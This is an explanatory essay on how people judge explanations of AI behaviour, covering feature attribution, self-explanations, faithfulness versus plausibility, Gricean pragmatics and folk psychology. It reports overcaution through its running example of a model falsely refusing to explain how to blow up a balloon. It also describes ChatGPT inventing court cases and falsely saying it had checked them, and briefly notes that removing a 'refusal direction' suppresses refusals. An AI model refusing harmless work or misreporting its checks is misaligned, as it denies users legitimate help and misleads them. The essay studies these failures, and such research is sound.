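# How people read explanations of AI models' behaviour, and what makes those explanations credible

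## What counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, and what does it mean to find one credible?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model produced a particular output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, often billions of them. A training procedure adjusts these settings until the outputs are good, so people cannot explain an output by looking up a rule that a programmer wrote. A language model is a neural network that continues a text roughly a word at a time. When it gives a surprising answer or declines to give one, somebody has to work out why. Researchers have developed several methods for this, known as explainable AI, and language models also write their own explanations. Whether readers believe an explanation is a separate question from whether it is true of the model.

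### One refusal, four explanations

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B extra training in refusing dangerous requests, then asked it, "How do I blow up a balloon?" The model apologised, wrote that it could not help with "anything that could potentially cause harm or damage", and advised caution when handling balloons. Researchers call this a false refusal. Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, collected safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a request about killing the lights. They attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which the model reacts to the dangerous sense of a word and misses the meaning of the sentence. Developers now test for the problem, and Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests while still helping with harmless security work. The balloon refusal is a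 minor failure by a small model, but it makes a good example because the request was plainly innocent and the refusal clearly wrong.

Someone might explain the refusal by showing the user the request with the words "blow up" shaded red. This shading comes from feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods by how they produce the scores. Some delete or mask a word and record how the output changes. Others compute gradients, which measure how sharply the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the large one for inputs close to the one being explained, and Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Kim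 and Kim blanked out one word at a time and measured how the model's certainty about the first word of its reply changed. The shading therefore depends on which tool a person chose, what they replaced the word with and what they measured. Certainty about the first word is a proxy for refusal, and a different proxy might lead to different words being shaded.

The reply also gives a reason in the model's own words, that the answer might lead to harm. A model's verbal account of its own answer is a self-explanation. Sun separates systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. In the predict-then-explain order, the model draws its answer from p(answer | request) and its explanation from p(explanation | request, answer). This makes the explanation post-hoc, because it has to fit an answer that already exists. The balloon reply follows this order, with the apology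 first and the reason after it. The "I" in the reply is the model's own only in a limited sense, because Kim and Kim had trained the model on 256 replies to unsafe requests that a larger model had rewritten. Each rewritten reply opened with one short refusal and then gave at least two sentences of reasons, and the balloon reply has the same layout.

Many models write out steps before they answer, and this reasoning text, or chain of thought, can also serve as an explanation. For the balloon, an invented example might read, "The user wants to blow something up. Explosives injure people. Decline." The model writes this explanation too, but it generates the answer with the steps already written, so they can influence the answer, though they may not. Sun points out that researchers introduced reasoning text to raise scores on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. A coherent set of steps can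 still make an answer look reasoned when something else determined it. When Kim and Kim put "Let's think step by step." in front of their test requests, the refusal rates changed slightly, in no consistent direction.

A researcher may instead point inside the network and say that a particular component switches refusal on. While a model processes a prompt, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took the average list for prompts that call for a refusal and subtracted the average list for harmless prompts. The difference is a "refusal direction". Adding it to the internal state makes a model refuse even innocent requests, and removing it suppresses many refusals. Arditi and colleagues had earlier attributed refusal to a single direction of this kind. Joad and colleagues found several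 distinct ones in three models of seven to nine billion parameters, and concluded that the single-direction account is incomplete. Here a person, rather than the model, is making a general claim about many prompts and supporting it with experiments. None of those experiments involved the balloon example, so applying the claim to it takes a further step.

Other claims about a model's insides concern a circuit, a small part of the network's internal connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. A refusal circuit would be the set of connections through which the words of a request lead to "I'm sorry". A direction is a pattern in the network's activity, so the refusal direction is not a circuit. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's input or internal state, which a researcher makes to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a researcher might change the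 input by asking how to inflate a balloon instead of how to blow one up, or change the internal state by removing the refusal direction. Researchers grade such claims on a ladder of causal evidence, where interventions rank above correlation.

### Explaining a refusal and defending it

A justification argues that an answer is correct, whatever process produced it. Suppose a model declines a request about how to blow up balloons. "Careless handling of balloons can hurt someone" is a justification for declining, though a weak one, and it would be equally weak if the model had decided by tossing a coin. "The model declined because the request contained the words 'blow up'" describes how the refusal arose but doesn't defend it. If anything, it makes the refusal look unreasonable. English uses "because" for both, which is a large part of why people confuse them.

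*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes human explanations as stories that people make up afterwards to justify their actions plausibly, and traces the aim of convincing explanations in AI back to this habit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such justifications can be useful. It regards a model's self-explanations as products of its ability to generate justifications, and proposes that people weigh them as arguments. In its medical example, the model lays out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor decides.

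Reading an explanation as an argument works well when the reader can check the argument independently. The doctor can compare the evidence with the patient, and then it hardly matters what went on inside the model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an explanation that misdescribes the model's decision process, which seems to conflict with the advice to read explanations as arguments. One way to reconcile the two is to ask what the reader wants to do. A justification is enough for deciding whether balloons are dangerous, but the reader needs to know about the process to predict whether the model will also decline "How do I shoot a goal in football?", or to retrain it so that it stops declining.

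### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility and faithfulness are the standard terms for describing explanations of the process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained at the time that many authors conflated the two. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the balloon example shows both cases.

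The model's stated reason is plausible. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so someone reading quickly will probably not question it. But an experiment by Kim and Kim makes it much less credible as an account of the process behind the refusal. They trained five further versions of the model, and in each version's training data the boilerplate refusal appeared only in replies to requests containing one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". When they tested all five on harmless requests about shooting, the "shoot" version answered 72 percent, while the other four answered 88 to 90 percent. The requests were no more dangerous for one version than for another, so concern about harm cannot explain the gap, but a learned association between a word and an apology can. The effect is uneven across words. With 50 requests per word, the drop for "kill" was three requests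 compared with a model trained without any refusal statements, and answers to the "money" requests fell in all five versions.

Even so, the stated reason may be partly right. Suppose that the words "blow up" lead the network to class the request as dangerous, and that this classification produces the refusal. Then "I declined because this could cause harm" roughly describes why the model refused, even though blowing up balloons wouldn't cause harm. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out more generally that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it. We therefore cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether what it says about the world is true.

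Highlights can also be faithful without being plausible. Kim and Kim inspected by hand what the word scores pointed to in 153 harmless requests. For the model that had learned the standard refusals, the scores pointed to a risky word in 88 requests, to meaningless words in 48 and to words that bear on the request's actual meaning in only 17. A user told that the model refused her request because of a word like "do" would conclude that the highlighting tool was broken. If the measurement is sound, however, that explanation is accurate, and one that highlighted "balloon" instead would be more plausible but wrong.

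Researchers often score the plausibility of highlights by comparing them with the words that human annotators marked as relevant. When a model relies on odd cues, explanations that leave those cues out score higher. Sun compared three kinds of highlight and found that the kind linking pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but its agreement with the annotators traded off against comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness tests faithfulness by removing the highlighted words and checking whether the model's confidence in its answer falls. Such tests are proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so "faithful" in a research paper usually means that an explanation passed one of them. The proxies also conflict, and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cite work in which the explanations that scored best on one measure of faithfulness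 could score worst on another.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst mismatch, because it leaves the reader with a false belief and no reason to doubt it. Language models are prone to giving such explanations. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), developers train them in a way that makes their self-explanations plausible by default, without similar pressure to make them faithful. Plausibility still matters, because a faithful explanation is of little use to readers who cannot follow it or will not believe it. But it is dangerous to make an explanation more convincing before anyone has established that it is right.

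### Trust, reliance and credibility

Trust is an attitude that people report, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on a model's output or accepting it. People can have one without the other. A user who gets the balloon refusal might tell a survey that she trusts the assistant, then reword her question and try again. Another might say that he does not trust it at all, but accept the refusal and give up because it is the only assistant his school allows. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what users do. Herrewijnen and colleagues sketch a path from persuasive explanations to unwarranted trust and then to automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on automated advice, but each step needs its own evidence.

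Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes an explanation. It differs from reliance on the model, and one can rise while the other falls. For example, a user who comes to believe that the balloon model refuses requests merely because they contain alarming words will take its next refusal less seriously. In this case, relying less on the model leaves the user better off.

People can believe an explanation on good or bad grounds. One reader accepts the claim about a refusal direction because she has seen what happens to the refusals when researchers remove it. Another accepts it because it came with an attractive diagram, or because he assumes that whoever offers a reason is being truthful and relevant, as listeners ordinarily do under what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxims of conversation. If both are equally convinced, the explanation is equally credible to them, but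 it has earned that credibility only with the first, because credibility is earned when the evidence warrants the belief. A survey that measures only belief can't show whether the credibility was earned.

Satisfaction ratings are even less informative about these questions. They are easy to collect, but they measure how a reader felt about an explanation. A user could give the balloon refusal full marks for being polite, fluent and brief while disbelieving it. She could also hate a blunt note saying that the model misinterpreted "blow up", yet believe it. Her score would not show whether she trusts the assistant in general or whether she asked again. It also can't provide evidence of faithfulness, because she saw the text but not the model's process.

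Sun encountered a version of this problem when training models to score better on several measures of the faithfulness of reasoning text. Gains on some measures made the text visibly more consistent with the answer, but gains on others produced changes that were harder to notice, and raters can hardly reward an improvement they don't notice. Sun therefore treats ratings as a weaker measure of usefulness than tasks that test whether readers can predict what the model will do on new inputs (called simulatability), or whether they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In such a task for the balloon model, a reader might have to predict which of ten harmless requests it will decline next.

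## What do listeners assume when a person explains something, and do those assumptions hold for a model?

When people listen to an explanation, they take it to mean more than it literally states. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the four groups of maxims that Grice placed under this principle. Speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), should be relevant (relation), and should be clear, brief, orderly and unambiguous (manner). Speakers often fall short of this, but a listener who assumes that a speaker is cooperating can infer things the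 speaker never said. Grice called such an inference an implicature.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, give a simple example. A woman asks a man, "Do you have siblings?" and he answers, "I have a brother." The answer would be literally true if he had two brothers, or a brother and a sister, yet she concludes that he has one brother and no other siblings. She assumes, probably without noticing, that he knows how many siblings he has, that he understood the question to be about all of them, and that he could easily have added "and a sister." A cooperative speaker with a sister would have mentioned her, so she infers that he has none. Her inference depends on what he could have said but didn't. It would fail if he had misheard the question or was reading his answer off a card, even if the answer were still true.

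### Explaining as a form of conversation

In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton argued that explanations are conversations and follow conversational maxims. As Miller recounts, Hilton distinguished finding the cause of an event from presenting it to someone. The presentation succeeds when it fills a gap in that person's knowledge, so an explanation that suits one listener can be useless to another.

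Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, including work on how they explain each other's behaviour using everyday concepts such as belief and intention. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions instead of this research. One of his main findings is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which Miller calls the foil. Someone who asks why the balloon model refused may want to know why it refused this request and not one about inflating a balloon. The words "blow up" are then a good answer. If they want to know why it refused when last month's version answered, they need to hear about the new training. Both may have contributed to the refusal, but each is relevant to only one of the questions.

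People also select which causes to mention. A full explanation of the refusal would cover the wording of the request, the training data and billions of numerical settings, but listeners expect only one or two causes that they don't already know. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Participants picked out whatever was unusual and new to the listener, so their explanations changed depending on whether they believed that person already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. When a speaker leaves out a factor, she may therefore think it unimportant or assume that the listener already knows it.

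### Taking a speaker's word for it

A listener who understands what a speaker means still has to decide whether to believe it, a problem philosophers discuss under the heading of testimony. David Hume thought that people may rely on testimony because experience has taught them that reports tend to match the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that listeners trust speakers by default and need a reason only to doubt them. On either view, someone who accepts an explanation assumes that the speaker is sincere and had access to the facts. The philosopher Richard Moran adds that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, so you can complain to her if it turns out to be false.

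People don't make these assumptions about every speaker. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in a 2010 paper on "epistemic vigilance" that people routinely monitor whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw that is consistent with this. Participants received an account of a car accident that took false details for granted. They later recalled those details as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver.

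Listeners also adjust for what a speaker is able to say. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review an experiment in which a speaker looked into a refrigerator and said, "there are bananas and apples," without mentioning the pears. Participants wrote down why they thought the speaker had left them out. They attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker of the language. Mayn and colleagues summarise related work in which listeners lost more trust in a native speaker who said too little than in a speaker with a weak command of the language who did the same.

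These adjustments work because the listener has a fair idea of what might have gone wrong. Wu and Cai propose that people separately estimate how reliably a partner's words express the intended message and how much the partner knows. Hearing an accent gives a listener reason to lower the first estimate. Someone reading a chatbot's fluent prose gets no comparable warning that the chatbot may lack knowledge of how it reached its answer.

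### Silence, relevance and "because"

Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis on AI explanations in dialogue, distinguishes systems that people explain through an interface from language models, which in some sense explain themselves. His main example of an interface comes from the Swedish public employment service, which since 2020 has used a neural network to estimate whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. An attribution method ranks the inputs by importance, and the jobseeker reads that "primarily the following factors" contributed to the assessment. Staff wrote that sentence as a template, and the software fills in factors such as unemployment duration and city of residence. A researcher who describes a model is a third kind of speaker, an ordinary human speaker whose topic is a machine.

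If a human caseworker explains a decision without mentioning the applicant's age, the applicant may infer that age hardly mattered, by the same reasoning that ruled out the sister. That inference is unsafe with the Swedish tool, which lists ten factors. Age may have ranked eleventh, or the network may not take age as an input and may respond instead to something correlated with it. The decision may also have depended on a combination of factors that a ranked list cannot represent. Word highlights have similar limits. They can shade only words the user wrote, such as "blow up", so they cannot show the effect of a word the user left out or of the training replies from which the balloon model learned to apologise.

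The balloon model's reply doesn't mention the words "blow up" either. If a person had left them out, we might conclude that she thought them unimportant or had something to hide. The model's omission may reflect only what the replies it was trained on tended to contain. When researchers don't mention something, a reader has to consider what they looked for. Before Joad and colleagues found other refusal directions, it was natural to infer that the single direction was the whole account, but that inference was wrong. A reader can at least write to a researcher and ask whether she tested for others.

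An explanation that leaves nothing out can be too long to use. Berman imagines a bank that assesses loans with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. A complete explanation of a rejection would start with the fact that 88 of the 100 trees voted no, then go through the trees one by one. Tree 1 alone would require listing a dozen or so facts about the applicant's savings, debts and circumstances. That account would be faithful but of no use to the applicant. Designers therefore shorten it, and the applicant again has to work out what an omission means.

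Readers also draw conclusions from what an explanation does mention. Miller describes experiments in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about David raised the predictions for the 3-hour student and lowered them for the 31-hour one. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that participants had assumed the details were relevant. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the details had been picked at random from David's history, and the effect disappeared. So people can stop assuming relevance if they know how the information was selected. A jobseeker who reads a list of ten factors isn't told how they were selected, and a list with ten places will include a tenth factor whether or not it made any difference.

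Attribution tools, too, fix the foil (the alternative the behaviour is compared with) in advance. Blanking out a word compares the model's reply with the one it would have given without that word. That doesn't help a user who wants to know why the model answered the same request last week but not now. The refusal direction also has a built-in contrast, but a researcher can explain this to anyone who asks about a different contrast.

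Language models have the opposite strength, because they can respond to almost any foil a user puts to them. Their replies are usually relevant to the question, but it is less certain that they are relevant to the cause of the behaviour. An analysis in *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) suggests why. It examines a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and a Microsoft chatbot known as Sydney. When Roose asked Sydney for its internal code name, it apologised and said the information was confidential. According to politeness theory, people prefer a question to get an answer, and a considerate speaker who withholds one will soften the refusal with an apology and a reason. The balloon refusal has the same two parts. If a model has learned to give reasons when it refuses, the presence of a reason is weak evidence that this reason led to the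 refusal.

Jones and colleagues themselves take a more favourable view, arguing that people and chatbots build meaning together as they talk, and that a chatbot can take an active part in this without having intentions or any other inner state. That may be true of conversation in general, but a user who asks what caused a model's behaviour needs a reply that matches what happened in the network. A reply can be polite, apt and meaningful without doing so.

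The maxim of manner tells speakers to avoid ambiguity, but the word "because" can introduce either a cause or a justification. Miller takes an example from Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." For someone with a hand under the tap, this explains why the water is hot. For someone who hasn't touched it, it justifies the claim that the water is hot. Human speakers usually know which of the two their listener needs, though they can also exploit the ambiguity. Berman invents a caseworker who turns down a man's claim for sickness benefit. She says he could do other jobs, which justifies the decision but hides its cause. Her actual reason is that he lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud, so she suspects he is faking.

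A chatbot's "because" is ambiguous in the same way, and the user can't resolve the ambiguity by asking the chatbot to clarify, since the answer would be another self-explanation. The Swedish template is clearer on this point because it presents the factors as having contributed to the assessment, but it doesn't show how they contributed. A jobseeker can't tell whether her city of residence counted for or against her, and a caseworker complained to interviewers that one sometimes cannot understand "what tilts the scale".

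### Can a language model speak for itself?

The maxims of quality matter most for self-explanations, because they cover both sincerity and access to the facts. An attribution tool has no beliefs, so sincerity doesn't apply to it. Its scores have a real connection to the model because it computes them from the model's own responses, but Berman points out that they are approximate and can be wrong. A researcher can be insincere or mistaken, but other people can repeat her experiments and hold her accountable for what she said.

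In a well-known legal case from 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that upon "double-checking" it had found the case, which was available in legal databases. A colleague who said this would either have looked up the case or be lying. The lawyers evidently assumed that ChatGPT, too, had looked it up. The court sanctioned them because they, unlike ChatGPT, could be held responsible.

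In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) uses this episode to warn against treating a model's explanation of its answer as an account of how it produced that answer. The model produces both in the same way, by predicting one word after another. A true account would have to draw on facts about the process behind the answer, such as the training data, the model's numerical settings or its internal activity. If the model has no access to those facts while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and explanation together doesn't help, because although they may then influence each other, the explanation still has no special connection to the process. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" and describes them as "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications". He proposes that chatbots state that they cannot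 explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer, which he thinks can help users think critically.

One reply is that a statement can carry information about its source however it was produced. A doctor can learn about a patient's lungs from a cough, although the patient isn't describing anything. The same network produces both O and E, so E may vary with whatever led to O. If the balloon model cited the words "blow up" exactly when they changed its answer, its explanations would be informative even though it wrote them by predicting words.

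Sarkar's own examples allow for this. He counts LIME as a genuine explanation, although it doesn't use the model's internal activity. He acknowledges one study in which a model's own attributions performed about as well as LIME's, though he gives more weight to several others in which models misrepresented the reasons for their output. If LIME's output counts as an explanation because it names the influential words, a model's output should also count when it names them correctly.

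The condition about access is also doubtful. Sarkar states it as an "if" and then proceeds as though it were met. Berman makes a similar assumption when he writes that language models keep no internal state from which they could reconstruct their earlier inferences. But most language models are transformers, which compute each new word partly from the internal states they formed while processing earlier words, including the states from which they produced O. Some trace of the process is therefore available to the model. Experiments, including tests built on Grice's maxims, are needed to find out whether training has taught a model to use that trace when explaining itself.

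Sarkar is still right that readers should not presume a model has access to what produced its output. People often lack such access too. Berman describes a man who expects rain without knowing which sights, sounds or changes in the air gave him the idea. He can keep to the maxim of quality by admitting that he just has a strong feeling, and on Reid's view of testimony, we may believe him until something gives us cause for doubt. A model's self-explanation is more like a reading from an uncalibrated instrument. It could be accurate, but readers need evidence from the model's behaviour before relying on it, so Hume's demand for a track record fits this case better than Reid's default trust.

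### What people infer from machine speakers

Few experiments have tested whether people draw weaker or different implicatures when they think a machine is speaking. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites a review of 51 studies on language use between people and computers, which found that researchers had concentrated on how well the machines perform and had largely neglected the human listener. The existing experiments concern coloured shapes, spatial directions and drone alarms, not explanations of a model's behaviour.

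The most direct evidence comes from a guessing game. A participant sees three objects, including a red square and a red circle, and receives the message "red". The rules allow the sender to say "circle" but not "square". A cooperative sender who meant the circle would have said "circle", so "red" must mean the square. Mayn and colleagues model this inference with a number λ between 0 and 1, which expresses how confident the listener is that the sender chooses the best message instead of picking any true one at random. A sender who means the square has to say "red". A sender who means the circle says "red" only when picking at random, and then half the time, which gives a probability of (1 − λ)/2. If both objects are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule yields

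P(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ).

A listener with full confidence in the sender (λ = 1) is certain that it is the square, while one with no confidence (λ = 0) still gives the square a 67 percent chance. Only a listener who ignores the sender's options considers the possibilities equally likely.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, told 40 people that the messages came from ChatGPT and had them divide 100 points among the objects. On average they gave the square, or its equivalent in other rounds, 60.4 points. Participants in the earlier study had given it 70.8 points when they believed the sender was an adult and 56.8 when they believed it was a four-year-old. Asked to explain one of their choices, 11 of the 40 in the ChatGPT group reasoned from the message the sender hadn't used, compared with 17 of 40 for the adult and 6 of 40 for the child.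 Half of the ChatGPT group said they had guessed. An average below 67 points also suggests that many participants weren't thinking about the sender's options at all, so low confidence in ChatGPT can't fully explain the result.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether ChatGPT could do the reasoning the game required, most participants rated its ability very highly. The paper's title suggests one interpretation, that people consider the chatbot clever but don't expect it to cooperate. The ratings may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had just explained the correct reasoning to the participants. The comparison also relies on groups from a different study. The ChatGPT group had little experience with the chatbot, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale, so people who use one every day might respond differently.

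People's beliefs about machines change. In *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, Loy and Demberg (2023) gave people spoken instructions that they could interpret from their own viewpoint or the speaker's, such as "the book on the right" when the two face each other. Participants used their own viewpoint more often with a computer than with a human partner, and more often with a modern-looking computer than an outdated one. Earlier work had found the reverse: people made allowances for a limited machine. Das and colleagues take the newer result to mean that people now expect a capable machine to have adapted its message to them. People who expect this have more reason to read meaning into what the message leaves out.

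In their own experiment, Das and colleagues had 114 people monitor four simulated drones on a screen with 24 changing numbers and no colours to mark a problem. Before each scene, a briefing told participants about some of the faults to come. For one group, a voice assistant shortened "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low" when the briefing had made it clear which drone was meant. For the other, it always gave the full alert. People in the first group resolved the shortened alerts only 2.6 percentage points less often than the full ones, and clicked on the right number about half a second sooner after the alert began. They were evidently willing to complete a machine's message from what they already knew. No group believed that a human was speaking, so the experiment can't show whether people would do this more readily for a person. The inference was also safe here, because the designers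 had programmed the assistant to leave out what its listener could supply. The designers of the Swedish tool did not do this when they cut its list off at ten factors.

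## Do people explain a model's behaviour the way they explain a person's?

To fill in what a machine's message leaves out, people need some idea of how the machine works, and most of what they know about behaviour comes from dealing with other people. If a man gets up and opens the refrigerator, his wife will say that he wanted a beer and thought there was one left. Belief, desire and intention are folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday ideas people use to explain what others do. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) describes them as a framework that guides how people attend to behaviour, explain it and try to control it.

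*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) summarises research by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe on when people call an action intentional. The agent must want an outcome, believe the action will lead to it, intend to perform the action, have the skill to do so and be aware of doing it. On this account, people won't say that a beginner who hits the bullseye with her first dart did so intentionally, because she lacks the skill, even though she wanted and meant to hit it.

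People also distinguish a person's reasons from what caused those reasons. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. "Because he broke the window" states her reason, since she could have had that thought while deciding. "Because she is a tyrant" may be equally true, but she would hardly have thought, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Her tyranny is part of the causal history of her reason, meaning it helps explain why she had it. Malle, Knobe and Nelson's *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* describes how traditional attribution theory sorts explanations into those that cite the person's dispositions and those that cite the situation, with no separate category for reasons.

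The balloon model's reply is worded as a reason, that the answer could cause harm. The training replies that taught it to apologise are part of the causal history. A listener can usually stop at Jessie's reason because it figured in her decision, but the causal history may be the only explanation for the model's reply.

### Shapes, robots and cars

People explain even the movements of simple shapes the way they explain a person's behaviour. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a 90-second animated film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group to write down what happened. Only one student in that group described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and described collisions between the shapes as fights. Other students were told to treat the shapes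 as persons and were asked about their character. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97 percent called the large triangle aggressive or a bully. The free descriptions are more striking because the students who wrote them had not been told to see the shapes as persons.

People can describe something this way without believing that it has a mind. Thellman and colleagues point out that someone watching a Donald Duck film understands that Donald is angry with the chipmunks for stealing his pancakes, without believing that Donald exists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the underlying strategy the intentional stance. Someone using it works out what a system ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. His example was a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the electronics or the program, so her best hope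 is to work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. This works because the designers built the machine to find good moves, but the same strategy would not have led anyone to predict the balloon refusal.

Thellman and colleagues compared how people explain the behaviour of a person and a robot. They showed 47 people pictures of a woman called Ellis doing things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake, and showed 43 others pictures of a humanoid robot, also called Ellis, doing the same things. Participants rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour. In about four-fifths of the comparisons, the ratings for the woman and the robot did not differ detectably. With groups this small, a modest difference could easily go undetected, and participants might have explained the robot differently in their own words than they did by rating causes from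 a list. Where the ratings did differ, people tended to find personality a better explanation for the woman's behaviour. They were also slightly more willing to see a purpose behind the robot's mishaps. For example, they rated a conscious goal 1.4 out of 7 as an explanation for the woman burning the cake, and 2.3 for the robot.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 participants short animations of a blue car in traffic and asked them to explain its behaviour in their own words. Different prompts asked for different kinds of explanation. In one animation, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. A purpose-based (teleological) explanation of the stop was that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians". A mechanistic one cited what had influenced the car,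 here the two people waiting to cross. A counterfactual one described a change that would have led to different behaviour. For example, without pedestrians, the car could have sped up at once.

Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations, with five to seven ratings each. The researchers averaged the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality. Mechanistic explanations scored an estimated 0.10 higher than counterfactual ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), and purpose-based explanations scored 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.13). Both advantages are small, and purpose-based explanations did no better than mechanistic ones. In a separate analysis, raters gave higher marks for quality and trustworthiness to explanations they thought referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whatever the prompt had asked for. This perception predicted their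 marks better than anything else the researchers measured. However, the same people rated both how good an explanation was and how much it referred to purpose, so someone who liked an explanation may have been more generous on both.

The low ratings for counterfactual explanations may be partly due to the prompt, which called for changes to the scenario, not reasons for the car's actions. In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones for an app's decisions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat such a simple system as a rule and a self-driving car as an agent.

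Their most quoted result compares self-driving cars with human drivers. Half of the people who wrote explanations read throughout that the blue car was self-driving, while the other half read only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations or how good they thought the explanations were. So people write about a self-driving car in much the same terms as an ordinary one. The result doesn't show that readers accept talk of purposes as readily for machines as for people, because the rating questions called the car self-driving for everyone.

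The explainers had seen only the animation, and nobody in the study knew anything about the car's software, so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether purpose-based explanations help people predict what a car will do, and they warn that a company could use such explanations after an accident to draw attention away from its engineers.

### What an explanation leaves the reader to guess

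If readers explain a machine's behaviour as they would a person's, an explanation has to tell them what they would want to know about a person, or they will guess it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, turn this idea into a four-part checklist. An internal representation is how the actor represents the world, accurately or not. Representation causes are the things in the world that led to that representation. External causes affect the outcome without affecting the representation. A contrast case is an alternative in which one of these had been different, and it plays the role of Miller's foil.

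They illustrate the parts with a self-driving car crash. Debris covers the car's camera, so the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h and drives at 50. The car then hits a bump that it could not have observed, leaves the road and hits a wall.

The internal representation includes a limit of 50 and the rule that the car should stay within the limit. The sign, the camera and the debris are representation causes, because changing any of them could have changed the limit the software read. The bump is an external cause, because without it the software would still have misread the sign but the car would not have crashed. The contrast case might be counterfactual, such as the same drive with a clean camera. It might also be a real event, which Jacovi and colleagues call "bifactual", such as a drive down this road last week when the camera was clean and the car went at 20 and arrived safely.

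Leaving out any part of the explanation can lead to a different mistake. Someone who hears only that debris covered the camera may think the car couldn't see at all, and expect it to swerve at random whenever the lens is dirty. Someone who hears only that the car took the limit to be 50 may conclude that it can't read signs, and ask for new software when the lens just needed cleaning. If the explanation omits the bump, speeding alone seems to have made the car hit the wall.

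Jacovi and colleagues then review the common explanation methods, assuming the reader sees the AI as an actor. Each method leaves out at least one part.

| Method | What it supplies | What the reader has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Showing similar training examples | A contrast case | The cause and the representation |
| Showing the training examples that most influenced the output | A contrast case and a cause | The representation |
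| Feature attribution | A cause, and for images or sound a contrast case | The representation, and for text the contrast case |
| Detecting a concept inside the network | A representation | The cause and the contrast case |
| Removing a concept to see whether the output changes | A representation and a contrast case | The cause |
| A short rationale in the model's own words | A representation | The cause and the contrast case |

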